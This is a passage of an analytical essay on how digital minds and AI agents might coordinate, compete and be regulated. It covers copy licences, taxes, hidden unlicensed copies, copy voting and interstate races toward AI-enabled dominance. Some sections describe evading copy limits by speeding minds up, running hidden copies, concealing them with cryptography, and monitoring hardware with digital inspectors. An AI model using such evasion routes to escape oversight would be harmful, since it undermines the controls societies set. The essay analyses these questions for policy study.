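The agents ran the same model, so differences in ability can't explain the drop from 62% to 16%. When agents working at the same time failed on colliding tasks, it was most often because each agent's half worked alone but no available method could combine the two. Sometimes the agents agreed on a good design in their messages and still failed, for example because each left the merging to the other. Giving each agent the other's instructions recovered most of the loss, which is encouraging for Patel, but on colliding tasks it took 2.7 times as much computing as a single agent. Taking turns used much less computing. However, as Mediratta and colleagues point out, a hundred agents taking turns would each have to wait for ninety-nine others, so the waiting time grows with the size of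 the organisation.

These agents were working for different people, and a team with a common goal might do better. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs that were meant to cooperate, using the older models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pairs succeeded on 25% of tasks, a rate around 50% lower than when one agent did both parts. But Mediratta and colleagues cite large teams of agents that have successfully worked together to search for mathematical proofs.

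Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each the same computing budget. The average effect of using a team was close to zero, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, teams did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object, while a team assigned the recipe and the inventory to different agents and used up its computing budget on messages between them.

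We can't infer much from these experiments about the largest organisation digital minds could form. The agents mostly exchanged text, couldn't merge, and worked in very small groups, and better training might remove many of their mistakes. But the experiments do support Hanson's view that shared values aren't enough for coordination.

### Large groups without a manager

Another kind of experiment tests groups that nobody manages. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three language models to write strategies for a game about a shared resource, such as a forest. In each of 20 rounds, every player takes either a modest share of the stock or twice as much. The stock grows back completely if everyone takes the modest share, but if everyone takes double in even one round, it is permanently used up. The researchers asked for some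 strategies that would benefit the group and others that would benefit the individual player.

In a further simulation, 512 users tended to switch to whatever model and attitude earned more. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible outcome for welfare and 100% is the best, users ended up at 91% when they played in groups of 4, but at 15% in groups of 64. This is probably because four cooperative players sometimes end up together by chance and others copy their success, but 64 cooperative players almost never do. Groups of 64 reached only 50% even when all their strategies came from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and were meant to benefit the group.

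The players couldn't talk, recognise one another or rewrite their strategies during a game. So Willis and colleagues give a reason to think large groups need some organisation, but their results don't show how large an organised group could be. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery proposed and voted on their own rules. When fish were plentiful, this raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed all five, which is closer to the situation Malthus described, though five agents are too few to represent a society.

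### Planning without prices

A firm that buys chips can see what other firms would pay for them. But if one division of a firm makes chips and two others want them, head office has to estimate which would use them better. It can use outside prices as a guide, but there are fewer of these the more of the economy the firm owns, and there would be none if it owned everything.

This is the most serious difficulty for Wei Dai's economy run by one AGI, because loyalty doesn't help with it. An honest division may still not know what its chips are worth elsewhere. Patel makes a similar point, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that any internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which companies get from profits and losses. A company that grows too large may keep getting better at something its customers don't want. Patel therefore expects much larger firms, but doesn't think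 the economy must end up as a single firm.

Wei Dai suggested that a giant firm could keep separate accounts for each division and close those that lost money. Shah had pictured each division as the only one in its field, which would leave the firm nothing to replace a bad one with, though he wasn't sure this would happen. But the firm could run two divisions in the same field and give more computing power to the one that did better. Branwen observes that successful human companies can't clone themselves because they consist of people, but an AI firm could copy an entire division and test variations on it. The firm would have to pay for the duplication, which would also bring back competition, this time between its own divisions.

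Rival divisions are also less useful if they all think alike. Suppose nine managers vote on a decision and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong about once in 1,100 decisions if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies that make the same mistakes. The firm could employ different kinds of mind to avoid this, but those minds might also have different values, and the firm would then need some of the auditors and incentives that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

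It is unclear how much better a computer could plan than a human ministry. Wei Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals once predicted from theory that Soviet planning would outperform markets. He called this a warning about predicting the future from theory, which he was doing himself.

### Minds that merge and separate

Millidge thinks easy coordination could change the size of minds as well as firms. A pharaoh who could send out an exact copy of himself, and stay in constant contact with it, would not need to fear his generals. Millidge compares the result to the evolution of animals from single cells. Animals are far larger than bacteria, and their cells can specialise, while a bacterium has to do everything for itself. Superminds might grow by a similar process, and at some point it might be better to join the largest one than to stay outside. This could end in a single mind, which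 Millidge doesn't expect ever to break up.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unity is permanent. Suppose separate minds have a 1% chance of uniting in any century. If unity is permanent, they will almost certainly have united after 500 centuries. But if a united mind has a 4% chance of splitting in any century, the minds will be united only a fifth of the time in the long run.

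Splitting might start from within. Millidge calls one danger "mind cancer", in which some members of a supermind begin to reproduce for their own benefit, like the member of a lineage who secretly makes an extra copy. A supermind that grows by persuasion also needs aims that newcomers can accept. A mind that doesn't care about paperclips has little reason to merge with one that wants nothing else. (Conquest would avoid that problem.)

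Millidge also describes an alternative based on slime moulds, whose cells live separately, come together to reproduce, and then disperse. Digital minds might likewise merge for a project and separate when it is finished. Coase's theory gives this idea some support. As Patel explains it, firms exist partly because nobody wants to rehire all their employees and rent a new office every morning. If minds could assemble an organisation in a second, they would have less reason to keep it together between projects. So the technology that makes very large organisations possible could also make them temporary, and after each project their members would compete for the next one.

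### Breaking up efficient companies

Governments might stop companies from growing even where growth would be efficient. Shah expected existing institutions to keep companies from becoming too powerful, as they do now. Wei Dai understood the law to forbid a merger only if it would substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. A merger between existing monopolies in different industries, like the motor and fan companies, might do neither. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would still apply, but neither of them claimed to know the law well.

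Wei Dai argued that AGI would weaken one argument for competition law, that very large companies are inefficient. He granted that people would still fear concentrated power. Voters might then have to accept a real cost to keep companies small. In the earlier example, separating the motor and fan companies would raise the price of a fan from $50 to $75.

Competition law could also make life harder for digital minds. In the trade described earlier, where hardware costs $2 an hour, a single lineage would hold the wage at $4 an hour, while five equal lineages would push it down to $2.22. A court that split the single lineage into five would lower prices for customers, but it would also remove most of the income above subsistence that the lineage could have shared with its members.

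These laws also apply to companies, not to the governments that enforce them. Wei Dai thought some countries might nationalise all their productive resources and put one AGI in charge, perhaps under a supreme leader, to outgrow their rivals. Shah considered this the more dangerous possibility. He was fairly comfortable with a powerful government as long as the public could vote it out, but worried about one powerful enough, perhaps through AI propaganda, to win every election.

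## How a government could set the level of competition

Some of Hanson's critics think a single government could make its members compete as much or as little as it liked if it ruled every place where someone could run a digital mind and had no outside rivals. His forecast can't settle whether they are right, because it mostly assumes low regulation. In a passage of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he also assumes that ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other". A government that limited copying would be organising them to avoid that competition.

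In the earlier illustration, free copying multiplied a trade's workforce by 625 and cut the wage from $50 an hour to $2, the cost of the hardware. The table shows how various rules would affect the same trade.

| Rule | Workers (original = 1) | Hourly wage | Who gets the amount above $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 625 | $2 | Nobody |
| Licences for 100 | 100 | $5 | Whoever holds the licences |
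| Computers for 100 | 100 | $5 | Whoever owns the computers |
| Tax of $3 an hour on each worker | 100 | $5 | Whoever receives the tax money |
| Minimum wage of $10 | 25 | $10 | The workers, if they can keep it |

So a government that can enforce its rules can choose the wage. It has more trouble making sure that the working minds benefit.

### Licences, chips and power

Under the licence rule, anyone who runs a mind in this trade needs a licence, and the government issues enough for 100 times the original workforce. The wage is $5 an hour and the hardware costs $2 an hour, which leaves $3. If the working mind owns the licence, it can spend the $3 as it likes. If a firm owns the licence, it can hire any mind that would accept $2 and keep the $3. If the government auctions the licences, bidders will offer up to $3 an hour, and the treasury gets the money. In the last two cases the minds still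 live at subsistence, although the official wage is two and a half times the cost of their hardware.

Giving the licences to the minds might not help if the minds can sign them away. A lender could offer to pay for a copy on condition that the copy hands over $3 of every hour's wage, and a docile mind might agree to this before its copy existed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that consent isn't a reliable protection when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. The government would therefore have to prevent minds from selling or pledging their licences.

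The licence would also have to last as long as the mind wanted to live. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argued that economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often and use the hardware for minds that earn more. A cap on numbers doesn't relieve this pressure, because a firm loses money by leaving its licence with a slower worker. Even if a trade had few minds and high wages, every mind in it could be at constant risk of replacement.

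Owners could also get around a licence that only counts minds by running the minds faster. In Hanson's book, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An owner who gets $5 for an hour's work that costs $2 will want more hours of work from the same mind. Once all the licensed minds run 6.25 times faster, they do as much work as a workforce 625 times the original size, and pay for each hour they experience falls back to $2. To prevent this, the government would have to license computing power instead of minds.

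A government could limit competition directly by capping the supply of computers or electricity, and factories and power stations are easier to count than minds. Better software would still let more minds fit under the cap. If each mind needed half as much computing, the same computers could hold 200 times the original workforce, and the wage would fall to about $3.54. A mind that owned its computer would have $2.54 left after costs instead of $3, but its hardware would cost only $1.

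Electricity meters would reveal a large hidden population but might miss a small one. In 1994, Hanson imagined an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall, running on a hypothetical kind of tiny mechanical computer. It ran about 260 times faster than a human and used 16 watts. If power use is proportional to speed, a thousand such minds running at human speed would need about 62 watts, roughly as much as an incandescent light bulb.

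### Minimum wages and hidden workers

A minimum wage of $10 an hour gives each employed mind $8 an hour above its hardware costs. Customers pay for this through higher prices. An employer could take back the $8 by making its workers rent their computers from the firm at $10 an hour. To prevent this, the government would have to police rents, loans and fees as well as wages.

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries about a nastier kind of evasion, the enslavement of minds. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2006 that serfdom had disappeared in Europe by 1300 because enslaving people is pointless when free workers earn barely more than they need to live. Russia then opened rich new land to farming in the 16th century. Labour became scarce there, and the ruling class tied peasants to the land to avoid paying them more. Hanson expects a similar temptation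 if a mind costs $10 a year to run and free minds earn $100. Someone could copy ordinary minds onto secret computers against their will and torture them until they worked.

His solution is to let wages fall to near subsistence, so that slavery would bring in little extra profit. That would give up what the minimum wage exists to protect. But his warning applies to every limit in the table, since each one makes an hour of work worth more than it costs. A hidden copy earns its owner $8 an hour under the minimum wage and $3 under a cap of 100. Under a cap of 400, the wage would be $2.50 and a hidden copy would earn 50 cents. A government that couldn't enforce a strict limit might therefore choose a looser one that people had less reason to break.

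### Paying for a new mind in advance

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a rule that protects minds without raising wages. Before creating a new mind, the parent would have to set aside enough wealth to guarantee it an adequate life with no further help. Suppose the law requires $500,000. At 4% interest, this earns $20,000 a year, enough to run a $2-an-hour computer day and night with about $2,500 left over. Because endowed minds wouldn't need wages to stay alive, wages might fall even below $2 an hour, but no mind would have to accept them.

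This rule makes copying depend on saving. A mind that saved $20,000 a year could afford a copy about every 25 years (ignoring interest), so its lineage would grow about as slowly as a human family. Lenders would have little reason to pay for copies, since the copy would own the endowment. Bostrom and colleagues would also allow occasional "free" copies while the economy was growing, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

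A parent could get around the rule by making short-lived copies. If it inherits the endowment when a copy ends, it can use the same $500,000 to make a new copy every day. The government could stop this by taking back the endowments of deleted minds, but it would also have to cancel any promise by a copy to return the money.

Rich lineages would gain the most, because they could endow many copies while a poor mind might never afford one. In the long run, the rule would also favour lineages that spent as little as possible on anything except new copies. Selection would still change what their members wanted, even though none of them would ever be destitute.

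### Taxes and guaranteed incomes

A tax can produce the same wage as a cap. If every working mind is taxed $3 an hour, copying is profitable only until the wage falls to $5, which happens when the workforce reaches 100 times its original size. The government then collects $300 an hour for each original worker. If it gives this money to the original workers, they get six times their old wage of $50 without working, while each digital mind keeps $2 an hour after tax.

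If the government instead pays $3 an hour to every working mind, including new copies, the tax has no effect on copying. Each copy pays $3 and gets $3 back, so owners keep making copies until the wage is $2. The dividend can lift digital minds above subsistence only if making a copy doesn't create another claim to it. For example, the government could stop registering minds for the dividend once the trade had 100 times its original workforce. Each registered mind would have $5 an hour while it worked, and any later copy would have to share its parent's dividend or live on $2.

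A guaranteed income has the same problem. Bostrom wrote in 2004 that if a welfare programme promised uploads a minimum income and let them reproduce freely, it would go bankrupt very quickly even if the economy grew extremely fast. Suppose a treasury can pay 10 billion humans $20,000 a year each, and it admits 10 million digital minds that double in number every month. After ten months there are about as many digital minds as humans, and an equal share is about $9,900. After another ten months it is $19. Even if the treasury's revenue had grown tenfold in the meantime, the share would be $190, far too little for a human to live on.

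Dividing the money according to need could be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

Payments could be much larger if only humans could claim them. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that once the world economy has doubled about six times, 5% of output could give every human $40,000 a year. But if the number of claimants also doubled six times, the payment would fall to $625, and a population of digital minds that doubled monthly could grow that much in half a year.

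Shulman and Bostrom think a society could avoid this only by favouring humans over digital minds whose claims are at least as strong, by restricting copying, or by some of both. To test whether restrictions would be fair, they imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would probably limit this by requiring parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. If such limits would be acceptable for humans, they may be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce as quickly. This is a good argument for restricting new copies, but not for denying support to minds that already exist, since a child from the reactor would have done nothing wrong.

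They also propose a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and digital minds get the rest. In an economy a million times larger than today's, that share would be 100 times what the whole world now produces. Humans could therefore do very well while taking little from anyone else, as long as the digital minds kept to the agreement.

### Catching unlicensed copies early

All of these rules fail if enough people can run minds in secret. Suppose an unlicensed lineage starts with one hidden copy for every million licensed minds and doubles every month. After 10 months it is still only about a thousandth the size of the licensed population, but after 20 months it is about the same size.

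By then the trade in the example would have 200 times its original workforce, and the wage would have fallen from $5 to about $3.54. Less than three months later, hidden copies would have pushed it back to $2. If inspectors noticed the lineage only when it reached 1% of the licensed population, more than 13 months would have passed, and they would have less than seven months left.

The lineage could easily pay for this growth, because a hidden copy that earns $5 an hour can rent its own computer for $2 and has enough left to rent one and a half more. To grow this fast, the lineage would have to find that much hardware without anyone noticing. If it could get only enough computers to double once a year, it would need 20 years to match the licensed population.

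Inspectors who can't find every copy can still shrink an unlicensed lineage if they work fast enough. If the lineage doubles each month, they must shut down more than half of its copies every month. If they shut down only 40%, it grows by 20% a month and catches up with the licensed population in a little over six years.

Shutting down hidden copies is a problem because they may be the victims of the crime. If a government refuses to delete innocent minds, it must find hardware for them, and promising to do so could encourage people to make more. The government could afford to rescue a thousand such minds much more easily than a billion, which is another reason to look for them early.

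Bostrom and Shulman think a society with many digital minds would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold one, including private computers. To make inspections less intrusive, they suggest using a digital inspector that could have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of everything else. Everyone could read the inspector's source code to check how it worked. But they also say cryptography might make some activities easier to hide. Hanson warned in 1994 that people might use it to conceal copying even from a world government.

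Catching a copy doesn't help much if neither it nor its lineage fears the penalty. Bostrom and Shulman point out that personal punishment won't deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, so the law might have to punish their creators or obstruct the group's goals instead. Hanson's 1994 article mentions a workable if imperfect rule that holds all copies of a mind responsible for what any of them does, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the risk. Suppose each hidden copy works for 1,000 hours at $3 an hour, and inspectors catch one in ten. The lineage makes $30,000 from every ten copies, so the fine for each one caught would have to be more than $30,000 to make hiding copies unprofitable.

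### Changing what competition rewards

Even a perfectly enforced cap wouldn't control which minds get the licences. Suppose a mind spends a tenth of its time on music. At a wage of $5 an hour, it earns an average of $4.50, so after paying $2 for hardware it can offer $2.50 for a licence. An equally able mind that never plays music can offer $3. If the government auctions the licences, they will all go to minds that never play music, although the number of minds hasn't changed.

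To address this problem, Bostrom proposed in 2004 that a singleton change the "fitness function", meaning how a mind's traits affect how much it spreads, so that eudaemonic minds (conscious ones with interests beyond work) would do well. Suppose half the minds in the example play music. The government could tax the others 25 cents an hour and pay the money to the musicians. Both kinds would then have $4.75 an hour and could bid the same amount for licences. With a slightly larger subsidy, musicians would outbid the rest and spread.

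Bostrom applied the same idea to minds that outsource their thinking to specialised modules. A government that banned outsourcing would lose a lot of output, since by assumption modules do many tasks more efficiently. A tax would let people keep using modules where they were most valuable. Bostrom also suggested separate tax codes for different kinds of mind, perhaps combined with a ban on the most dangerous kinds.

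He didn't want to reshape the whole economy. Machines that feel nothing could be very useful to the eudaemonic minds he wanted to protect, and might even increase those minds' resources. The government would need to act only where such machines reduced the total room for eudaemonic minds.

Bostrom doubted that it would be enough for minds that love music to pay for it themselves, without a subsidy. More productive rivals might rob them or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. The music lovers' tastes might change over time, or they might create descendants with different tastes. Even if a million people wanted music-loving minds to exist in the distant future, each might spend their money on something else because a single contribution would make almost no difference.

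Bostrom's proposal depends on the government being able to tell which minds deserve the subsidy. Any official test gives minds a reason to pass it with as little effort as possible. For example, a mind might hum a few notes each hour to qualify as a musician, and selection would then favour minds that did only that. Consciousness would be even harder to test for, because nobody has a test that everyone accepts. Bostrom's argument shows that a government could steer selection, but the government would need to understand minds very well to get the results he wanted.

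The proposal also reduces output, which is one reason he thought only a singleton could sustain it. A government with rivals would risk falling behind them.

### Votes that can be copied

A democracy that limited copying would also have to protect its elections. If each copy needed to exist for only an hour to vote, and hardware cost $2 an hour per copy, 100 million votes would cost $200 million. The copies might share all of the original's political views, so whoever paid for them might not have to persuade them. Bostrom and colleagues add that someone could save money by designing simpler minds that met the legal requirements and voted the same way.

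Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds were a large majority of voters, ordinary democratic principles would give them control of transfer payments and property law. They could presumably also repeal limits on copying. A government that waited to restrict copying until after the first election in which copies could vote might therefore be too late.

According to Bostrom and colleagues, a democracy would have to deny some people an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever was able and willing to pay for copies. One way to deny equal votes is to make copies share their original's vote. If a voter made 999 copies, each of the thousand minds would have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could gain influence by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might adopt such a rule if they could duplicate themselves. But a single human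 and a lineage of a billion workers could then have equal say over how those workers lived.

Hanson has suggested giving more votes to minds that run faster. A thousand copies running at a thousandth of human speed might then together count as one human voter, which would stop people from buying influence with huge numbers of slow copies. Bostrom and colleagues object that this would give extra votes to minds that can afford fast hardware or need it for their jobs.

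Bostrom and Shulman also think the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. They say this could be justified even if those copies had the same moral status as everyone else.

A government could also design its voters. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the rules protecting humans, and that design later generations to want the same. They admit that many people would object to engineering a child's loyalties, but reply that a programmer has to give an AI some preferences, so there may be no natural default. That's a fair point, but it leaves open whose preferences the programmer should choose. And if a government designs its voters to approve of its laws, their approval isn't evidence that the laws are good.

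### Accepting uploads or taxing them

Hanson expected voters to fear uploads and demand that politicians ban them or restrict copying. In 1994 he advised accepting uploads or, at worst, taxing them and their copies and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He thought uploads would increase total wealth so much that almost everyone could gain. With the tax, wealth would grow more slowly than under free copying, but still faster than without uploads. He recognised that governments have often failed to arrange such deals, partly because the losers are hard to identify.

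This plan would protect humans from the fall in wages but do little for the copies. Hanson didn't think they needed help. He reasoned that a mind that chooses to make many poor copies instead of staying rich and alone must prefer that outcome, just as parents accept the expense of having children. The comparison works for minds that chose to copy themselves, but it is less reassuring for a mind that made no copies and lost its job to another mind's copies.

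Hanson also argued against delaying the technology, because a delay would make the change more sudden and its results more unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so when uploads arrived, their owners could copy them cheaply and run them fast from the start. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. Such a sudden change could also bring military and social instability.

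That is a strong argument against a delay in which nobody prepares, but a government could use the time to set up inspections and limit the number of copies in each lineage, which would stop the first few dozen from taking every job. Bostrom and colleagues also think appropriate arrangements may have to be in place in advance, because a population of digital minds could reach Malthusian conditions very abruptly.

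Finally, Hanson warned against keeping uploads apart from humans. Short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they have tall friends and might worry that blond people would be next. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, he wanted uploads to live and work among humans, and to borrow and lend through the same banks. He thought it might be unwise to banish them to space or the sea, and especially unwise to treat them as property or tax them very heavily.

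The last warning limits how far a government could follow his advice. He conceded in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, a tax on uploads transfers money from the poor to the relatively rich. In the illustration, the tax takes $3 of every $5 that a digital mind earns, and could pay $300 an hour to humans who no longer work. The digital minds, which would outnumber humans a hundred to one, would then have the same reason to resent them.

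## How rivalry between governments could undo the limits

Suppose two countries that run digital minds start with economies of equal size. One limits copying and its economy doubles every 18 months, while the other lets anyone make copies and its economy doubles every 12. After six years the first economy has doubled four times and the second six times, so the second is four times as large. After 12 years it is 16 times as large.

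The cautious country's economy has grown 256-fold in 12 years, and if its limits work, its digital minds live well above subsistence. But its neighbour's economy has grown 4,096-fold over the same period, and the cautious country's leaders may wonder how long they can safely keep the limits.

Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage for digital minds could put a country at a disadvantage, and that a more competitive world would select more strongly against countries with costly rules. For example, if most governments were slow and cautious about the first emulations, an emulation economy would grow in the few places that quickly allowed it, and those places "would soon dominate the world."

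Shulman made a similar argument about national regulation. If economies double every few weeks, an advantage in growth could soon give one country most of the world's economic and military power. If two economies start equal and one doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four, the first will be about 20 times as large after a year. Shulman thought other countries might drop their own rules to avoid falling behind, or that the leading country might spread its values as its power grew, perhaps by force.

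Many countries today keep expensive rules without being taken over by a neighbour. One reason is that growth rates now differ so little. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2%, the first needs about 140 years to become four times as large as the second. Few governments plan that far ahead, and a country that falls behind has generations to change its rules.

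Some limits would also do less damage than others, because a rule that makes an economy smaller doesn't always make it grow more slowly. In the earlier illustration, a trade had 625 times its original workforce under free copying and 100 times under a cap. If the wage equals what the last worker adds to output, the cap reduces the trade's output, after hardware costs, by 36%. A country that lost that much in every trade would be about eight months behind a rival that doubled every year. If the country raised the cap as fast as its economy grew, it could keep wages at $5 and stay eight months behind, unless the rival invested its extra output in growing faster.

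A cap that never rose would be far more damaging, because a growing supply of workers makes these economies grow so fast. The endowment rule would also be far more damaging if a mind needed 25 years to save for one copy while the number of minds abroad doubled in months. Hanson and Shulman are therefore right to worry about limits that slow growth, but a government under pressure from rivals would have some options besides abandoning its limits.

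### When a larger economy becomes power over others

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how one country might come to dominate without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. But if an economy grows faster as it gets bigger, a lead widens even when both countries have the same rules. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

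Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly growth speeds up. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and grows at 10% a year, while another starts with 1 and grows at 5% (so k is 0.05). After five years the first is three times as large as the second. After nine years it is 11 times as large. In the tenth year the formula gives the first country infinite output, so real growth would have to depart from it before then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets a similar result from a different formula.

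Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world, because the countries it leaves behind could trade with one another and grow as one large bloc. Forethought concludes that the leader therefore needs more than half of the world's output. The United States now has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

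The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that lagging countries can copy technology the leader had to discover. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected copying technology to get much harder once AIs did the research, since no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. Copied technology would only partly help a country that limits the copying of digital minds, because it might have every invention its rival has and still produce less with fewer workers.

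Producing more doesn't automatically give a country power over a smaller one, especially one with nuclear weapons. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work) could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved that state's forces too suddenly for rivals to keep up and stopped nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate. If progress were gradual, rivals could run their own projects and stay roughly level.

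Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point about retaliation on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They argued that even a country with a massive lead in AI can't fully impose its will on a rival that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. But AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country might then build enough hardware, quickly enough, to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

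If one economy is 16 times the size of another, it can spend 5% of its output on finding and destroying the other's missiles, and the smaller one would have to spend 80% of its own to match that. A lead in output therefore gives a state power over its rival once it can buy ways around the rival's weapons faster than the rival can replace them. The leader also has to use what it buys. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a state can be first to a breakthrough and still fall behind if it doesn't put it into operation.

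The slower country can foresee this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might risk a limited attack on a rival's data centres and chip factories if it expected the rival's project to destroy its security permanently. In the opening example, the faster economy is only 26% larger after one year. If the slower country fears its position in year 12, it has the most reason to act in year one, when it is still nearly as strong as its rival. The growth gap could therefore cause a war well before it made either country dominant.

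A leading country might also leave its rivals alone and take resources nobody owns. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected much of the rest could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow this way may be more likely than an immediate attack, which would bring heavy losses. Once one side was overwhelmingly stronger, though, it could coerce the others with little loss to itself.

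### Futures that nobody chose

If every government dropped its limits because it feared the others, digital minds could end up at subsistence even though no government wanted this. Assadi (2023), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, calls such an outcome an evolutionary future, meaning that competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A competitive society does not necessarily count as one, since people may set up competition for a purpose, as they do with elections. A compromise that satisfied nobody completely would also count as chosen.

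Assadi's main historical example is farming. A given area of land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake because nobody had chosen it for humanity.

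Assadi grants that modern countries have been able to keep inefficient policies. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although he thinks they would be more competitive if they didn't. He attributes this freedom to two conditions that may not last. People today earn far more than they need to live, so they can afford some inefficiency. Technology also changes too fast for competition to weed out inefficient practices. If growth and invention eventually slow down, competition could eliminate those practices.

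He thinks that a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future.

### A government over all the others

A world government, as Assadi uses the term, would have a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere that humans or their successors live. It could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but cause long-run harm, and no rival would gain by allowing them. It might also use its power badly or leave competition alone, so he claims only that it would make a choice possible.

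Countries might agree on global limits. Governments already copy one another's policies, and Assadi mentions that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. But international bodies mostly can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons. Withholding help may not stop a country from copying minds if it expects copying to make it dominant.

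A new ideology could change this faster than institutions could. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking which state might come to rule the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, and hardly anyone would have foreseen the rise of Islam, which began in Arabia soon afterward.

Conquest is the other route. According to Assadi, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That last figure is too high. Britain's output rose from 1/99 to 15/85 of the rest of the world's, an increase of about 17-fold. The same increase would take a country from 15% to about 75%, and reaching 95% would require an increase of more than 100-fold.

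Digital minds might allow one country to dominate the world. If its output doubled every 12 months while the rest of the world's doubled every 18, its share of world output would grow from 15% to half in seven and a half years, and to 95% in about 20. But Assadi notes that several countries might speed up at almost the same time, leaving the balance of power much the same. The historical evidence is also mixed. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to cities and then to empires, which suggests a trend toward larger political units, but no state has ever ruled the whole world.

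### Coordination without a ruler

In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, found a way to share their fishing grounds without anyone in charge. They agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved along by one every day, so over a year everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. Assadi takes the case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that groups often manage shared resources without a state or private ownership.

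Countries have done something similar on a global scale. They agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although no world government could force them to.

The limits on fishing and CFCs were easier to maintain than a limit on copying digital minds would be. A fisher who took someone else's spot would presumably meet its rightful user there, whereas a government could run extra minds in a building that looks like any other data centre. Extra minds might also help a country conquer its neighbours, which extra CFCs could not. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a lineage with copies in many countries could withstand the actions of any single state, which would make the limit even harder to maintain.

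Agreement would be easier if everyone wanted similar things. Assadi considers whether people might come to agree about morality, or discover that many of their political disputes were really about facts. He also discusses Ben Garfinkel's argument that rich countries have less to gain from fighting over resources, because people usually value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Assadi objects that this is a fact about human psychology today and could change. It seems likely to change among digital minds under hard competition, because selection would favour minds that always wanted more hardware.

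### Defences that let a society ignore its rivals

For thousands of years, farmers couldn't reach some remote islands. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, in the Indian Ocean, may have remained hunter-gatherers for this reason. Their way of life didn't have to be efficient, because the sea protected them from people with a more efficient one.

A society of digital minds with good enough defences could limit copying in the same way and ignore growth elsewhere. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that none can affect another. Some futurists think distance may make defence easier than attack in space even before then.

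Assadi doubts that anyone can tell yet whether technology will ultimately favour defence. The Andamanese lost their protection when ships improved, so a defence has to keep working as technology advances. A successful attack on a digital society is also worth more to the attacker than one on a human society. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a human population destroys a country's production, while an attacker who hacks a digital population can replace the minds and keep the hardware running.

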